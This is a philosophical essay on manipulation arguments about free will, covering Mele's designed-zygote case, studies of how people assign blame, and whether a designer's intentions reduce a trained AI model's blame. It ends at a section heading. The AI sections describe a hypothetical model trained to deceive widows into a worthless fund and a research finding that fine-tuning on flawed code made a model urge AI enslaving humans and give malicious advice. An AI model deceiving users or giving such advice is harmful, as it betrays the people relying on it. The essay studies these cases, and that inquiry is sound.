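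Influences that are harmless one at a time could add up to an excuse, but we need to know what accumulates. It can't be the effect of formative circumstances, because nobody is responsible for how they shape him, whether a goddess or chance supplies them. Transformative circumstances are more promising. Suppose that Ernie, at nineteen, finds a wallet on a bus, hesitates, keeps the money, and hesitates less the next time. Diana built his zygote with the wallet in mind. But Bernie also hesitated and kept the money, and on Schlosser's definition he is partly responsible for becoming less scrupulous. Ernie contributed just as much to his own change. Schlosser needs to explain how Diana's planning cancels that contribution, but he relies on his intuition about the case.

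He also gives a strategic reason for rejecting the no-difference premise. A compatibilist who accepts it and blames Ernie has to admit that ordinary life is no better for responsibility than a world where someone has designed everybody. This gives compatibilists a good reason to hope that the premise is false, but no evidence that it is.

### Schlosser's dilemma

Schlosser uses the same point to defend a dilemma he takes from Kearns. The dilemma extends Kearns's objection to the Ernie premise to cover any story in which someone manipulates a determined agent. If the manipulation helps to excuse the agent, the story can't support incompatibilism. If it doesn't, there should be stories in which determinism alone clearly excuses someone. But stories without a manipulator assume what the incompatibilist is trying to prove, and in stories with one, the manipulator always seems to be what excuses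 the agent.

Todd replies, much as Pereboom does about the neuroscientists, that Diana's role is only to help us see that Ernie is innocent. Schlosser mainly answers that Todd repeats the mistake of splitting the story in two. We can't attribute Ernie's innocence to the ordinary part of his life by ruling out the making of the zygote as its source, because the manipulation lies in how those two parts are related.

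The dilemma is a problem for incompatibilists, but it doesn't show that Ernie has an excuse. A hard-liner like McKenna can accept it and say that Diana's involvement makes Ernie seem innocent when he isn't. To conclude that Ernie and Bernie differ in responsibility, Schlosser must also rely on his judgement that Ernie is excused because Diana fitted his zygote to its circumstances.

### Exceptional conditions

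Ferenc Huoranszki also thinks that determinism isn't what excuses Ernie, but he looks for the explanation in the state of the universe around the zygote. In *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* (2021), he argues that Diana can't secure the fraud by her knowledge and skill alone. The rest of the universe must already be in a very particular state for the arrangement of a few atoms to settle what a man does thirty years later, and nothing that happens to him in between may break that link. Determinism doesn't guarantee such a state, because it concerns the universe as a whole and doesn't imply that a small change in one place can secure a chosen act somewhere else.

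Huoranszki compares this with a vote in which everyone except Ernie is evenly split and Diana controls Ernie's decision. If this happened at every vote, Ernie would in effect be a dictator. Nobody would conclude that majority rule is a form of dictatorship, because Ernie's power would come from the freakish way other people's preferences were divided. Huoranszki thinks exceptional conditions likewise explain why Ernie isn't responsible, and that these conditions could also hold in a universe without determinism.

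If the conditions themselves excuse Ernie, they also excuse Bernie, whose surroundings are the same. Huoranszki allows that in a universe where such conditions always hold, people from ordinary zygotes might not be responsible either. On this reading, parity is true, and he rejects only the inference from these two men to everyone else in a deterministic universe. But he also considers the suggestion that the zygote works like a time bomb. If it does, he says, the best explanation of Ernie's innocence would be that another agent used him as a means, which is an excuse Bernie doesn't have.

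The explanation that appeals to use is more plausible. The exceptional conditions only make it possible for a designer to use someone. If they excused Bernie, he would be innocent because a goddess could have used a zygote like his, even though there was no goddess.

### Does wronging Ernie excuse him?

Diana does seem to have wronged Ernie. She made a person to bring about an event, and never considered what he might want. He would have good reason to resent her if he found out, even if he is glad to be alive and would not have existed otherwise. Garnett's account of subjection to another's will describes what Ernie has lost, though Garnett doesn't think losing it reduces blame. Calling Ernie a tool suggests both that Diana mistreated him and that he is less to blame for mistreating his neighbour. These are separate claims, and inferring the second from the first requires an argument.

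The best argument that Ernie is less responsible is probably about fairness. Suppose two people lose a raffle, one because of the draw and the other because the organiser removed his number. Only the second has a complaint. Ernie and Bernie both turn out to be fraudsters, but only Ernie does so because Diana arranged it. Blame is a burden, and it seems unfair to lay it on him for that, especially if she wanted him disgraced.

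But the man with the missing number has a complaint against the organiser, and that doesn't entitle him to take the prize from a winner who didn't know the number was missing. Likewise, Ernie's complaint is against Diana. His neighbour had no part in the plan, and it is hard to see why what Diana did to Ernie should weaken the neighbour's complaint against him. Diana also uses Eduard, who breaks a promise because she arranged it, but even Schlosser agrees that he is still responsible.

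*Manipulation and Moral Standing* argues that Diana has no standing to blame Ernie for carrying out her plan. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy, because incompatibilism is true. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* defends compatibilism by explaining Diana's lack of standing differently. An obvious candidate is her own involvement. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder can't decently reproach him for the burglary, but the householder can. If Diana's involvement explains why she can't blame Ernie, it doesn't stop the neighbour from blaming him.

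Changing Diana's motives helps separate the two claims. Suppose she wants Ernie to commit the fraud because she has worked out that his arrest will lead him to a much happier life. She no longer uses him solely for her own purposes, and he has less to resent. But he makes the same decision, with the same disregard for his neighbour, and it is hard to believe he deserves more blame because his designer was kinder.

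Suppose instead that Diana builds Ernie to pull a drowning child out of a river. If being her instrument reduces his responsibility, he should deserve less praise for the rescue than Bernie would. Some people may accept this, but it seems ungenerous to give a brave man less credit because Diana also wanted the child to live. Anyone who would excuse Ernie's fraud but give him full credit for the rescue is probably responding to the wrong Diana did him, since sympathy makes us reluctant to blame people but not to praise them.

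### Does Diana's blame come out of Ernie's?

Diana deserves a good deal of blame for the fraud. If that reduced Ernie's blame, he would deserve more in Mele's version where Diana is too mad to be responsible, simply because of her state of mind thirty years ago. Herdova can say that Ernie is equally excused in both versions, because a mad goddess can still form a secret plan and have an interest in its success.

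De Marco and Cyr cite arguments by Carolina Sartorio and Alex Kaiserman against the view that responsibility is a fixed sum, so that one person's share reduces another's. Kaiserman calls this the pie fallacy. In one of his examples, an assassin shoots and kills a man. In another, two assassins shoot the man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The first assassin does exactly what he did when he was alone, and his shot is just as deadly, so the second assassin's responsibility doesn't reduce his.

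Kaiserman thinks the result is different if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Each shot then only contributes to the death, so each assassin is less responsible for it than a lone killer would be. But the reduction doesn't depend on there being a second culprit, since it would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf. If we treat the making of the zygote and Ernie's decision as two such contributions to the neighbour's loss, Ernie might be only partly responsible for it, but then so would Bernie, because the natural formation of his zygote contributed just as much.

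Kaiserman concludes more generally that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on facts about him, the outcome and the relations between them. Other people can affect his responsibility only by changing those facts, for example by slipping him a drug that makes him violent. If this is right, Diana can't make Ernie less responsible than Bernie unless she has changed something about Ernie or his connection to the loss. A defender of manipulator-focused views will reject the principle, and the case of the assassins doesn't refute her, because neither assassin designed the other. Herdova also doesn't need to assume a fixed sum of responsibility. She can hold that Diana is fully to blame and that Ernie is still less to blame than Bernie, but she then has to rely on the claim that being a tool excuses Ernie.

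If the neighbour lost £10,000 and Diana repaid half, Ernie would owe only the other £5,000, but the neighbour wouldn't have to halve their resentment of him. Responsibility may seem like a fixed sum because compensation often is one.

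## Do people's judgements follow the designer's intention, and is that evidence?

Anyone who denies parity relies at some point on the feeling that Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie. Philosophers usually report this feeling as their own and expect readers to share it. Psychologists can test whether other people do by giving different groups stories that differ only in the designer's intention, and comparing how much each group blames the person who acts.

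### A government and its hungry workers

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw recruited 78 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk to read a story set in a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The government wrecks farm machinery and burns food stores, causing a food shortage. A group of industrial workers hears on the government news channel that a nearby village has plenty of food, so they raid it, steal the food and kill innocent people. Some participants read that the government had caused the shortage on purpose, as part of a secret plan to start a war. The others read that it had done so by mistake and felt terrible. The workers never learn of any plan.

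Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was planned. The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers) was 0.62, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

A government that wants a war might also behave differently from a clumsy one, for instance by making sure the workers heard the news. Phillips and Shaw therefore ran a second study, with 334 people, in which the government always plans an attack on a village called Shaki. In one version the workers attack Shaki, and in the other they hear about Shaki's surplus but attack Nobi, on the opposite side of the country, to the government's dismay. Average blame for the workers was 3.89 when they did what the government had planned and 4.27 when they didn't,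 a standardised difference of 0.22. Participants blamed the government almost equally in both versions, so they don't seem to have simply moved blame from the workers to the government.

This result gives some support to Waller's principle, under which Ernie is less to blame for the fraud Diana planned but not for the one against the neighbour's sister. Participants drew a similar but slight distinction. However, the second study changes what the workers do as well as how well it fits the plan. Hungry people who raid a village with food to spare have an obvious motive, while workers who raid a village that nobody has told them about look less desperate, and participants may have blamed them more for that reason.

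De Marco and Cyr describe the difference in blame as small, and point out that nothing in these stories resembles Sally's overnight change of values. Judgements about the workers are therefore a poor guide to Sally's case. They are a better guide to the case of Eduard, whose circumstances Diana arranged so that he would break a promise, and even Schlosser doesn't excuse Eduard.

### Taking a manipulator apart

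Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people in each. In all six of the stories they used, one person or thing makes another act, and somebody dies. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table onto a man, Cedric, who falls and dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, kills Cedric in the same way.

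Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. Across the six stories, the average was 5.74 when something like the pigeon started the chain and 3.52 when a manipulator did.

De Marco and Cyr object that these two cases differ in more than the manipulator's intention. The pill gives a presumably normal man a murderous desire, while the splash of coffee only prompts a man who was already ruthless, and that difference could explain the scores instead. They are responding to Deery and Nahmias, who cite the research in support of their theory of causal sources, and theirs is a good objection to relying on this pair of cases.

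It is less damaging to Murray and Lombrozo's other experiments, which add one feature of manipulation at a time. The businessman's score didn't change significantly when a human replaced the pigeon, when the human dropped the nut deliberately, or when he foresaw how the businessman would react. Three further features lowered it. The table describes these features using the Manhattan story, but the scores are averages over all six stories, for versions in which the second person means to kill. The last column is calculated from the published averages and spreads.

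| What the tourist does | Score without this | Score with this | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends the businessman to jump up, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 | 0.24 |
| Also intends Cedric's death, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.44 | 4.87 | 0.35 |
| Uses the mind-altering pill, instead of a nut and hot coffee | 5.42 | 3.63 | 1.17 |

Intention therefore makes a modest difference, and bypassing makes a much larger one. Ratings of blame alone show the same pattern, with the average falling below the midpoint of 4 only when the manipulator interfered with the second person's mind. When the tourist wanted Cedric dead but left the businessman's reasoning alone, as Diana leaves Ernie's, people still held the businessman responsible.

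Even the modest difference calls for some caution. The designer's intention to cause the death lowered the score only when the businessman also wanted Cedric dead, not when he merely foresaw the death. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded 202 people from that experiment and kept 480. They say such stories are hard to match closely without making them implausible.

Two other findings point the same way. Feltz tested Pereboom's cases about Plum and, according to Murray and Lombrozo, found that people excused an agent significantly less when a brain tumour had influenced him than when a person had. Pereboom thinks this kind of difference shouldn't affect the verdict. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied crimes in which one person instructs another to attack a victim. Participants blamed the attacker less when the instigator's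 intent was stronger. But the attacker knew what he had been asked to do, so he is more like Kirk, whose friend suggests a murder, than like Ernie.

### A goddess and a murdered aunt

None of these people was designed. Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* tested stories much closer to Mele's. In one, a goddess, Diane, knows for certain that if she creates a particular zygote in Mary, it will grow into a man, Bill, who will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to inherit her money. She creates it and never interferes again. Bill grows up as rational and self-controlled as anyone else. After long deliberation, he acts on his deeply held values and kills his aunt. In the comparison story, Diane decides not to create a different zygote, which would have become a bank robber, Ted. Mary then conceives Bill in the usual way, and he still kills his aunt.

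Cova analysed answers from 532 people and combined their ratings of responsibility, blame and deserved punishment into a score from −3 to 3. The designed Bill scored 1.90 and the natural Bill 2.73, so people judged the designed Bill less harshly, but 86 per cent still gave him a score above zero. The difference didn't depend on determinism. In a version where Diane made the murder only 95 per cent likely, Bill scored 2.23, still significantly below the natural Bill.

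The averages may hide some disagreement. Individual scores for the designed Bill varied more than twice as much as those for the natural one. This may be because most people blamed the designed Bill about as much as they would anyone else, while a minority largely excused him.

In a second study, with 1,111 people, Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and keeps it. Cova varied whether the goddess Diane created Bill and whether she could predict his acts with certainty, and neither made a significant difference to his score. Another 255 people read versions with no goddess. In the version where he kept the wallet, Bill scored 1.25, compared with 0.85 when Diane had created him and 0.92 when she hadn't created him but foresaw his act with certainty. If this pattern is real, a goddess who only foresees the act lowers blame about as much as one who creates the agent. Waller's principle doesn't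 predict this, since it applies only when the designer intervenes.

Cova's results suggest that non-philosophers see a smaller difference in responsibility between Ernie and Bernie than De Marco and Cyr suspect.

But Cova's participants are never told that Diane wants Bill's aunt dead, only that she knows what he will do and creates him anyway. Mele's Diana makes the zygote because she wants what Ernie's act will bring about. Murray and Lombrozo found that foresight alone made no significant difference, but intention made some. So Cova may well have underestimated how much people would excuse a man whose designer wanted the murder. Cova's study is good evidence about designers who foresee the act, but only indirect evidence about designers who intend it.

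### What a clean test would hold fixed

A better experiment would keep the agent's life, deliberation and act the same, and describe the designer in equal detail each time. There could be four versions:

1. Diana assembles the zygote because she wants the fraud to happen.
2. She assembles the same zygote for another reason, and foresees the fraud as a side effect.
3. She assembles it without knowing what the man will do.
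4. The zygote forms naturally, and Diana is elsewhere in the story.

Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of her intention, comparing the second and third the effect of foresight, and comparing the last two the effect of being made by somebody. Current studies tend not to separate all of these effects. Each version should also have a counterpart in which the man rescues a drowning child, because Waller's principle lowers praise as well as blame.

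Participants should rate Ernie and Diana on separate scales. In their first study, Cheung and colleagues converted ratings into shares of a total, which was reasonable for asking which of two people was more responsible. In a test of parity, however, this would lower Ernie's score whenever people blamed Diana more, even if they blamed Ernie just as much.

The experimenters should ask participants whether Ernie could see that fraud was wrong, whether he could have responded to a good reason to stop, and whether Bernie was any different. The answers would show whether people who excuse Ernie have accepted the story as written. It would also help to show some participants all the versions together, since a difference found when people read only one version may disappear once they notice that the two men think and act alike.

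### Noticing a difference or misjudging control

Suppose such a test found that people blame Ernie less because Diana wanted the fraud. A defender of manipulator-focused views could say that these people have noticed a real feature of the case. Phillips and Shaw's third study traces the lower blame to a sense that the government was controlling the workers, which may be correct. Murray and Lombrozo similarly suggest that a person who intends an outcome tends to find a way round obstacles, so the outcome depends more firmly on him and less on anyone else involved. This is close to Deery and Nahmias's theory, and it is true of Diana. If people blame Ernie less because they recognise her control, their reaction is some evidence that her control matters to his responsibility.

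People may instead be underestimating what the agent controlled because the schemer draws their attention. According to De Marco and Cyr, Daniel Dennett and Bruce Waller (not the author of the principle) suggested in the 1980s that the manipulator's presence affects our intuitions. Cova's results offer some support. Participants read that Bill had ordinary self-control and acted on his own values. Yet 18 per cent of those who read about the designed murderer leaned towards agreeing that he had no control over the killing, against 1 per cent for the natural one. The first group was also less inclined to say that the murder came from what he really wanted deep down. Ratings on that question statistically accounted for part of the drop in responsibility in the first study. In the follow-up, no significant drop remained once these ratings were taken into account.

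These ratings make it doubtful that everyone was judging a man exactly like his natural counterpart, and only a judgement about such a man counts against parity. They don't prove that a mistake about Bill caused the lenience, because someone who already felt like excusing him might have said that he lacked control to justify the feeling. Cova concludes that compatibilists can give a soft-line reply, because people don't see the two men as relevantly alike. That perception may explain why some people excuse the designed man, but it doesn't give him an excuse, because the two men are alike in the story.

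A second reason for suspicion is that Murray and Lombrozo found the influence also runs backwards. When the businessman wanted Cedric dead, people held the tourist less responsible, although the tourist had acted first and the businessman couldn't have influenced him. In the two experiments that isolated the tourist's intentions, this effect did not differ significantly in size from the tourist's effect on judgements of the businessman. It is hard to believe that a man who provokes a killing deserves less blame because the person he provoked also wanted the victim dead. So at least some of the leniency towards manipulated people may come from having a second culprit. Phillips and Shaw's fourth study counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which people share out a fixed amount of blame, but a second culprit could distort judgements in other ways.

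The good deeds are also hard to explain if people are detecting reduced responsibility. When Bill used his inheritance to create a homeless shelter, or returned the wallet, the designed man's overall score was not significantly lower than the natural man's. Cova suggests that people generally tend to think others are good deep down, so a good act seems to come from the real person however he was made. Sympathy for a man used by a goddess could also explain the pattern. If the designer's involvement itself reduced responsibility, praise should have fallen too, unless foresight without intention was too weak to have this effect.

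Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about complicated theoretical questions matter much. He would prefer to ask people who have thought hard about responsibility and remain undecided about whether it is compatible with determinism. Cova replies that responsibility isn't a technical notion, since philosophers took it over from everyday practice. He notes that Mele expects some of these agnostics to excuse Ernie for poisoning his aunt but to react differently if Ernie gives money to a homeless shelter. Cova found much the same pattern among ordinary people, so the two groups may be responding to the same things, which is a reason to be wary of philosophers' reactions as well.

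Showing that a reaction is unreliable doesn't show that parity is true. If people rate a wine higher when the label shows a high price, the label has distorted their judgement of the taste. But the label is relevant to the question of whether the bottle is a genuine 1961, although it doesn't change the taste there either. Someone who thinks designers matter can say that blame is more like this second question, so people are right to take Ernie's origin into account. The strongest evidence for this would come from participants who correctly say that Ernie and Bernie had the same control and reasons, but still think Ernie deserves less blame.

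## What would each answer mean for trained AI models?

Diana is imaginary, but the companies that develop AI models do design them to behave in certain ways, and can copy them exactly, which nobody can do with a human being. A model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to what people type. Its developers start with random weights and adjust them a little at a time until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of texts. They then fine-tune it, adjusting the weights further, often with examples of the behaviour they want.

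If a trained AI model does something wrong, does it deserve less blame because its developers wanted it to? The question arises only if the model meets the other conditions of responsibility. A thermostat doesn't meet them, so it doesn't deserve blame for a cold house, whatever its designer intended.

### Do present models qualify?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that present language models aren't responsible agents. Keshet holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the capacity to regard its acts as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are similar. The model calculates how probable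 each possible next word is, and a random draw then picks one, which Keshet points out isn't a choice. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps and compare several solutions, but Keshet thinks they do so by the same statistical process, without recognising any reason as a reason.

The point about randomness is correct but doesn't show much. Developers can switch off the random draw so that the model always produces the most probable word, and this makes it neither more nor less of an author. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. Keshet supports this by describing how models learn to predict text. But one could also describe neurons firing without mentioning meaning, and people's thoughts still mean something to them. Keshet also says that random draws play no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but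 many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own sampled answers. This doesn't show that models understand anything, but an argument based on how models are trained ought to cover it.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, take the opposite view of some AI systems that exist now or soon will. In their example, Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, registers the same facts and does the same thing. They hold that Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to moral considerations, meaning that he has no basic desire for what is right or good. They argue that Tesber lacks such desires just as literally, and so is also to blame.

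Altehenger and colleagues mean blame in a limited sense. To blame the taxi Tesber in this sense is to judge it ruthless because of what it did, and to disapprove. It doesn't involve resentment or imply that Tesber deserves punishment. It's easy to accept that the maker's intentions make no difference to this kind of blame, because Tesber seems equally ruthless whether its maker wanted a ruthless taxi or forgot to teach it to care about pedestrians. The dispute about Ernie and Bernie concerns the stronger kind of blame that a wrongdoer deserves just for doing wrong, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that Tesber deserves that.

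If Keshet is right, present models deserve no blame, whatever their developers intended. The rest of the discussion therefore concerns a possible model that meets every condition for responsibility except, perhaps, one about its origin.

### Does being engineered excuse a robot?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot with every capacity that responsibility could require may still not be responsible, because of how it got those capacities. Their hypothetical robot is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect critically on its values and adopt those it finds best supported by reasons. People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting the robot every capacity.

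Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's 1995 version of the life-history view. Mele held that a value isn't authentically an agent's own if it is compelled, which roughly means that the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to have it. He also imagined a devil who creates an agent with some such values already in place. The devil doesn't bypass any of the agent's capacities, since it had none beforehand, but Mele still counted the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. A robot can learn a great deal, but without an initial goal it wouldn't do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, that goal is the reward function, a rule that determines how much reward each result earns. Engineers supply the rule, the robot can't get rid of it, and it guides everything the robot learns.

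On this account, a robot could have an excuse that Ernie lacks. Mele stipulated that any values Ernie can't give up play no part in the fraud, whereas the reward function plays a part in everything the robot does. But it is doubtful that a trained model values its reward. The reward function belongs to the training procedure, which usually ends before the public uses the model. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for tidying may grow up to like tidy rooms even if she no longer expects praise.

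A more serious problem is that the argument may excuse people too. Babies are born with hunger, fear and a need for company. They didn't choose these drives and can't shed them, and the drives guide what they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on what kind of process determined a character, not on whether something determined it. At one point they say that robots can't be responsible because other agents designed them. That would distinguish robots from people, but it would also make their view manipulator-focused, and such views have difficulties with Ernie's case. They then add that compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent. If so, evolution can compel a baby's drives just as an engineer can compel a robot's, and it is unclear why only the robot has an excuse.

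Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't share responsibility for what they do together with people either. Gudmunsen, in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), objects that their defense doesn't answer Frankfurt and Fischer. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that determinism doesn't rule out responsibility, but Frankfurt and Fischer agree with that and still think a designed agent can be responsible. To answer them, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to identify a relevant difference between designed agents and ordinary people.

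### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, looks for that difference by comparing machines with companies. People make companies for a purpose, and companies aren't conscious, but we hold them responsible when they pollute rivers. Courtenage thinks a responsible agent must control its action, aim at it, and know what harm will follow. A machine seems able to meet these conditions much as a company does.

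But Courtenage concludes that a machine fails the condition about control, because its design works like covert manipulation. In his view, a person can still be responsible if a manipulator secretly makes sure that all their options harm someone else, provided they pick one that they really want. They aren't responsible if the manipulator changes their beliefs and desires so that they can't conceive of doing anything harmless. Courtenage thinks design is like the second case. It determines what a machine wants as well as what it can do, because otherwise its makers couldn't be sure that it would achieve their goal. Companies don't have this excuse, because they have human members whose free will isn't subject to the company's design.

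Courtenage argues that if a machine makes some choices at random, its reliance on chance is itself part of the design, and that if it rewrites its own code, it decides what to rewrite by standards the design gave it. The second argument seems to apply to people as well. People who revise their values have to start from values they already have, and the earliest of these came from their genes and upbringing.

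The comparison with manipulation also has the same weakness here as in Ernie's case, because the machine had no earlier desires for its makers to change.

Courtenage allows one possible exception, a robot whose only instruction is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how to do that. Its design might be weak enough for it to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak the design must be. Trained models may be closer to this exception than he suggests. He thinks design controls a machine because it assures the makers of the result, and developers of trained models often get much less assurance. It would follow that a model becomes more responsible as its developers become worse at producing what they want.

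### Can anyone design a responsible agent?

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen adapts Deery and Nahmias's causal-source view and proposes that an agent can't be responsible for an act whose causal source is another agent's action, whether or not the other agent intended the act. To show that intention doesn't matter, he imagines that Diana implants Ernie's zygote in Mary, foreseeing that this will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. Diana doesn't want this and regards it only as a side effect, but Gudmunsen thinks she has still manipulated Mary.

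Natalie, whom a storm made ruthless, meets this condition because storms don't count as sources, and Gudmunsen accepts that kind of result. Ordinary people usually meet it too, because their parents' actions are only weak causes of what they later do, and evolution and chance account for much of the rest. This reasoning doesn't apply to artificial systems. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing system is responsible, including those that learn, and that the best way to make a responsible machine is to let it evolve.

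In a later paper, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility. The theories differ in how difficult they make it to design such an agent. On the time-slice view, a designer only has to produce the right psychology. On the life-history view, the agent must also acquire its values in an acceptable way. On most manipulator-focused views, the designer must also avoid controlling what the agent does, which is awkward for a company that wants a reliable product.

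This seems the best-supported position of the three. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument and Courtenage's both need a principle that excuses machines without excusing people, and neither paper supplies one. But even if designed agents can be responsible, that doesn't settle whether a designer's intention affects how responsible they are.

### Two models with the same weights

Suppose Greta and Colin each develop a model that advises elderly people about their savings. Greta wants hers to cheat them. She chooses 50,000 example conversations because she has found in experiments that a model trained on them will steer customers into a worthless fund while assuring them that it is safe. Colin wants his model to be honest, but he takes 50,000 conversations from an old archive without bothering to read them. By coincidence, they are the same conversations in the same order, and he and Greta start from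 the same model and use the same settings. Training doesn't always give exactly the same result twice, but suppose it does here, so the two models have identical weights. Each model tells a widow that the fund is safe, and she loses her savings.

Ernie and Bernie had to live in different universes, but these two models could run in neighbouring offices. Suppose each knows that it is deceiving a customer, and would have stopped if it had seen a good enough reason. The main views give these verdicts:

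| View | Reasoning | Is Greta's model less to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slice | Both models act from the same psychology | No |
| Life-history | Both went through the same training in the same order | No |
| Waller's principle, T* | Greta intended the deception and trained the model to carry it out, while Colin didn't intend it | Yes |
| Causal-source | Greta would have changed the examples until they worked, while Colin's result was an accident | Probably |
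| Toolhood | Greta secretly uses her model to deceive, while Colin uses his only to sell | Yes |

The causal-source verdict depends on Greta's skill. If she had tried only one set of examples and got lucky, her decision would be no better a guide to the deception than Colin's, and her model would be the source of its own act.

Gudmunsen's version of the view might excuse both models, since it doesn't require an intention and he thinks developers are normally the source of what their systems do. It is harder to believe that Colin is the source of his model's deception. Diana at least foresaw what would happen to Mary, but Colin would probably have got an honest model if he had opened the next folder in the archive, so his decision doesn't predict the deception well.

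With software, it is also easy to choose a model without shaping it. Suppose Greta trains nothing, but tests twenty models that other people made, finds that Colin's cheats customers, and buys a copy for that reason. Under T*, Diana doesn't reduce Ernie's blame if she finds a suitable zygote and leaves it alone. But Greta deploys the model to her customers. If that counts as bringing about the deception, T* implies that her copy is less to blame than Colin's.

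A defender could reply that T* concerns particular acts, and that the same person can do one thing at somebody's prompting and another on his own initiative. That is a fair reply in general, but someone whose friend suggests a crime has at least heard the suggestion, whereas Greta's copy receives nothing that Colin's doesn't.

### When training has side effects

Diana knows everything her zygote will lead to, but developers often don't know what a round of training will do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or advice. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model general questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned. Some suggested that AI should enslave human beings, and others gave users malicious advice. The original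 model gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

They also ran a comparison in which the code was equally flawed, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The broader bad behaviour didn't appear. So the apparent motive in the training examples changed what the model learned. Greta never put her motive in the examples, so it left no trace in the weights.

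These side effects lead to an odd result under T*. Suppose a developer wants to sabotage its customers, so it trains a model on the flawed code, and the model also becomes malicious in other ways. It writes one customer a program with a security hole, and it tells another, who has a headache, to take a dangerous dose of a drug. The developer intended the first act but not the second, so T* implies that the model is less to blame for the program than for the advice. Yet both acts come from the same 6,000 examples, and if anything the advice looks more like a malfunction. Ernie's second fraud, against the neighbour's sister, raised the same difficulty, but that case depended on an invented Diana who planned only one crime, whereas trained models often behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

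Waller's defenders could say that the developer had a broad intention to cause harm, which covers both acts. That might be true of a saboteur, but not of a researcher who wants to study flawed code and is surprised by the rest. They could also ignore the intention and look only at what the developer did, as Gudmunsen does. That would probably remove the odd result, but they would then have to accept that the designer's intention makes no difference.

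Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody could predict a man's act thirty years ahead. A developer has an advantage over any physical Diana here, because it can run a model on a particular question, see what it does, change the weights, and try again. If random sampling is off and the software and hardware are the same, the model will normally give the same answer when a customer asks that question. Their argument is therefore weaker for models than for people, at least over short stretches of behaviour, though it is still hard to foresee everything that millions of users will ask.

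### Is fine-tuning like making Ernie or like changing Sally?

On the life-history view, the answer is the same for Greta's and Colin's models, but what it is depends on what kind of change fine-tuning is. Bypassing views excuse Sally but, as De Marco and Cyr point out, not Ernie, so the verdict depends on which of them a fine-tuned model resembles.

Fine-tuning a model for the first time looks more like design, because the model has no settled character for the training to destroy. Before that training, it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Fine-tuning a finished assistant looks more like Sally's case. Suppose a model has refused to help with fraud in millions of conversations over a year. A customer then trains it on a few thousand new examples, and by the next morning it helps people commit fraud.

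Even this model doesn't fit Mele's four conditions for an excuse very well. For a year, its values ruled out helping with fraud. The change was sudden and radical and happened without the model's consent, and the model may now be unable to resist the new behaviour. But Mele also requires that the agent was responsible for having its old values, as Sally was after years of trying to be kind. The model seems to have got its old values from its developer, in much the same way as it got the new ones. Some developers have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers and then train it on the results, which might give it a small share in forming its character. Mele excuses Mickey, the nice little boy, partly because of a modest contribution like this. A similar argument could excuse the model, although its contribution followed rules that its developer had written.

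After the psychologists finish with Sally, the kind woman is gone, but the original assistant still exists if anyone kept a copy of its weights. It may still be refusing to help swindlers elsewhere. When the old model stays in use, it seems more plausible that the customer made a new agent by copying and altering the old agent than that they changed the old one. If so, even late fine-tuning is original design, and the new agent has lost nothing that it ever had. If the customer overwrites the only copy, the comparison with Sally is better.

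On the life-history view, two models with identical weights could therefore differ in responsibility if they got those weights in different ways. One might have learned to deceive from the beginning, while the other was an honest assistant until somebody overwrote it. On the time-slice view, this difference in history doesn't affect their responsibility. The intentions of the people who chose how each model got its weights don't matter on either view.

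### Are the trained values the model's own?

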